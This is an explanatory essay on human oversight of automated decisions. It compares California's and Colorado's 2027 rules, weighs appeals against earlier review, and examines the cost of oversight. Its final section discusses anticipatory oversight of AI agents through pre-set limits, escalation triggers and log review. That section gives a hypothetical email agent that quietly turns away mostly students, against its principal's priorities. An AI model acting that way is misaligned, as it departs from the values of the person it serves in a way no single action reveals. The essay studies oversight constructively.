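Some laws let an organisation offer a human appeal after a decision instead of involving a person before it. UK law now does this for most automated decisions, and California and Colorado will do so in different ways from 1 January 2027.

California's rules apply only when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that this means a business uses the software's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To be involved, a person must understand what the output means and how to use it, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that review. This resembles the European test of meaningful involvement and has the same consequence.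 If a landlord's employee actually does all three things before rejecting a tenant, the rules don't apply to that decision.

If nobody does, the landlord must tell applicants about the software beforehand and either let them opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. An applicant who opts out goes through another process before any decision is made. With an appeal, the software rejects her first and she has to ask for a person. The landlord decides which option to offer, and will probably choose appeals if few applicants use them.

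An employer or a college doesn't have to offer applicants an opt-out or an appeal if it uses software solely to assess whether they can do the job or the course, provided the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected job applicant in California may therefore have no right under these rules to have a person look at her application at any stage. She also can't easily judge from outside whether the software meets those conditions.

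Colorado's law covers more systems. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision about matters such as work, housing, lending or public benefits, even if a person makes the final choice. A landlord who uses a score therefore can't avoid the law just by having an employee consider the score. The law excludes trivial and clerical uses.

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those that software makes without human involvement | Those that software materially influences |
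| Organisations covered | Businesses above a threshold for revenue or use of personal data | Any size, including nonprofits |
| Before the decision | A detailed notice, including any right to opt out | A short notice that the organisation uses the software |
| After an unfavourable decision | Information about how the software reached its output, on request | A plain description within 30 days, and correction of wrong data on request |
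| Human review | An appeal, if the business offers no opt-out | On request, where commercially reasonable |

Colorado describes the reviewer in more detail than California does. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the signed law defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone who has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, considers the primary evidence, is trained for the review, and has access to information about the software's inputs, limitations and principal factors. The reviewer also must not "default to the system output". Few laws address rubber-stamping so directly, but it will be hard to prove that a reviewer who agreed with the software merely deferred to it.

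The words "commercially reasonable" could weaken the right considerably, because the companies that reject the most people, say 50,000 a year, most need review but can also argue most convincingly that they can't afford it. Timing also weakens the right. A landlord has 30 days to send the description of the decision, which also tells the applicant how to request a review. By then someone else may be living in the flat, and even a careful reviewer could offer the applicant only an apology or a place on a waiting list.

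### How Colorado moved review to the end

Colorado had planned to act earlier in the process. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to manage risks and assess a system's impact. That law never took effect, and the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the new law replaces those requirements with notices, explanations after unfavourable outcomes, and human review on request.

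Developers must still give their customers instructions in advance for using and monitoring the software and, where applicable, for human review. The August draft rules would require these instructions to cover both aggregate data and the analysis of a single output that influenced a decision. A landlord would therefore know how to check the software but would have no general duty to assess its effects before using it on tenants.

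The state's attorney general must adopt rules before 1 January, and the details were still changing this autumn. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), the August draft specified who may carry out a review and what records an employer needs to prove it happened. Another employment law firm, Ogletree (2026), noted that the draft strengthened the independence of the review. The draft would also make companies describe the role of any human reviewer. For example, a landlord might explain that software produces a score for setting deposits and that an employee reviews the score together with the data behind it. An applicant who received this explanation would know more than most people do now, but would not know how carefully the employee reviewed the score.

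The attorney general issued a revised draft on 6 October and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups asked for more time. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted at least 12 months between the final rules and the duty to comply (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had promised only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. As a fallback, the Chamber proposed phasing in the duties, starting with the most important ones, such as human review.

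Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if he thinks it can be corrected. A company can use that time to add training or an appeals desk, but if it kept no logs, it cannot go back and create genuine records of what its reviewers did.

### What an appeal can and cannot replace

An appeal works like selective review, except that the affected person chooses the cases instead of a program. Suppose a bank refuses 4,000 applications in a month, 200 of them wrongly. Appeals come from 20 per cent of the wrongly refused applicants and 3 per cent of the others. Reviewers then receive 154 cases, of which 26 per cent are mistakes, compared with 5 per cent of all refusals. Applicants can also give reviewers facts that the software did not have. If the reviewers correct 70 per cent of the mistakes they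 see, they correct 28 of the 200.

The other 172 mistakes remain, mostly because 160 people never asked for a review. The numbers are invented, but any low rate of appeal would leave most mistakes uncorrected. People who appeal are also likely to be those who know their rights, write confidently and have time to wait. And the bank cannot learn about wrong approvals from appeals, since nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received.

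Experiments suggest that people nevertheless value appeals. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge automated loan decisions. The researchers varied whether applicants received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether applicants could contest the result. The ability to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. They found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. A study of this size could miss a small effect, but the results suggest that a bank that wants to seem fair should tell applicants about its appeals process before it mentions its human reviewers.

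People also care how an appeal is conducted. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) had people choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They considered a human review in which they could take part the fairest, partly because they thought it most likely to produce a favourable outcome. An appeal in which staff reread the file without hearing from the person and replied after two months would provide a human reviewer but lack the other two features.

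An earlier experiment, *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020), tested several forms of appeal against decisions to remove social media content. None made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal. Participants often objected to the rules or to automation itself, which an appeal about a single decision can't change. Losing a social media account is different from losing a loan, so the studies don't directly contradict each other.

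None of the three experiments compared review before a decision with review after it while keeping the reviewer and the cases the same. They also measured opinions rather than how many mistakes were corrected. They can support the claim that an appeal makes a decision more acceptable, but not that it protects people as well as earlier review would.

### Is early oversight cheaper?

Advocates of early oversight often claim that it saves money. McClune writes that oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after", but measures neither amount. Business groups also lack figures. The Chamber of Commerce complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost, and asked for one before the state decided how much time companies should get.

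The best-known official estimate of what human oversight costs comes from the European Commission. When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected deployers to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time to oversee a high-risk system. At an assumed €30 an hour, that pays for about 170 to 270 hours. A bank that reviewed 10,000 applications a month for 12 minutes each would need 24,000 hours a year. The estimate might fit a system that one employee checks occasionally, but it is far too low for reviewing every case. It also doesn't compare the cost of starting oversight early with that of starting late.

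Software engineers have long claimed, similarly, that programming mistakes become many times more expensive to fix the longer they go unnoticed. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested this on 171 software projects in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* and found that late fixes did not consistently take much more effort. They measured programmers' time, which is only part of the cost of a wrongful refusal, but their result is a good reason not to assume that adding a log or an override button later costs ten times as much.

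The large sums, such as the payouts in Michigan and Australia, come from harm that built up before anyone acted. Late action can therefore be very expensive, but these two cases are not a random sample, and nobody knows what effective oversight would have cost in either.

Waiting can make financial sense for the organisation. Suppose a bank can install a log before launch for €30,000, and the log would save it €490,000 in repairs and compensation after a serious failure. Installing the log early saves the bank money only if the chance of such a failure is above about 6 per cent. This calculation leaves out the losses of people who never complain, because those losses cost the bank nothing. Early oversight can therefore be worthwhile for society as a whole even when it is a poor investment for the company paying for it.

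### AI agents and limits set in advance

Reviewing individual decisions becomes much harder when software carries out a whole task. An AI agent at a bank might request documents from an applicant, order a credit check, correct an address, compare incomes and draft an offer without waiting for instructions. If processing one file takes 50 steps and an officer spends 96 seconds on each, checking the file takes 80 minutes, in which time the bank could have processed the application by hand. If the officer reads only a monthly summary, the agent has already acted on every file by the time the officer sees it.

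Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people should do more of their oversight before the agent acts. In their example, an agent handles email for the head of a research group and declines meetings on her behalf, each time for a sensible reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She considers mentoring an important part of her job and would object to this pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

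Under their proposal, she would write down in advance the terms on which the agent may act for her, which they call a normative agenda. Applied to the bank's lending agent, it could contain:

- purposes, such as completing each file within three days without pressing applicants for documents they don't need
- limits on authority, such as never sending a refusal, contacting an employer or changing a recorded income
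- considerations for unclear cases, such as giving people with irregular work a fair chance to explain their earnings
- triggers for calling a person, such as conflicting documents, an unfamiliar type of income or a sudden rise in abandoned applications

The agent then works within these terms. Afterwards, a person reads the logs and the reasons the agent recorded, looks for patterns like the one with the students, and revises the terms. Baum and colleagues would still have a person intervene during the work, but only when a trigger is met, so that the person deals with three difficult files a day instead of watching thousands of harmless steps.

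Trading firms already control their software in a similar way. But a limit on the value of an order is much easier to write than "a fair chance to explain", and software can enforce it exactly. Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can list every relevant consideration beforehand, so they expect people to keep revising the agenda.

Their account also divides responsibility when something goes wrong. The person in charge is at fault if she wrote careless terms or did not read the logs. The provider must answer for the harm if the software could not represent the terms properly or the agent did not follow them. If everyone did their job and harm still occurred, Baum and colleagues argue that the person in charge must still explain what happened to those affected, though she may not deserve blame. Under this duty, which they call strict moral answerability, a bank could not tell an applicant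 that nobody is responsible because nobody could have foreseen the agent's mistake. The duty is moral and does not settle who must pay compensation.

Baum and colleagues consider their approach compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act. For example, readable records help an overseer monitor the system, and triggers that return control to a person help that person intervene or stop it. The division of duties between provider and deployer is less certain. The deployer would normally write the agenda, but EU law treats a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider. It is unclear whether detailed instructions to an agent could count as such a modification. This matters to a bank that doesn't want a provider's obligations.

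Written terms can also become a formality. A bank could produce a long agenda, schedule monthly inspections and change nothing, yet still have an impressive file to show its regulator. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this danger and don't claim to remove it. Their argument is philosophical, and they have no experiment showing that agents overseen in this way do less harm. They also doubt that current agents can meet their conditions. They conclude that, if this kind of oversight proves necessary, organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents can meet those conditions, which many companies are unlikely to do.

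The UK's data protection regulator is still deciding what to expect of those companies. On 8 October 2026 it opened a call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the 37-page document covers six themes, including security, accountability and automated decisions, and suggests what the regulator may expect on agents' permissions and logging. The document creates no binding duties, but the answers will inform the planned statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The regulator has already settled that companies remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously, as Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*.

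A bank can tighten an agent's permissions within minutes of discovering a problem, so permissions are among the easiest parts of oversight to change. But the bank can't take back emails the agent has already sent, or an applicant's bank statements that it has shared with another company. The permissions therefore need to be narrow on the first day, when the bank knows least about what the agent will do, and the bank can widen them as the logs justify it.
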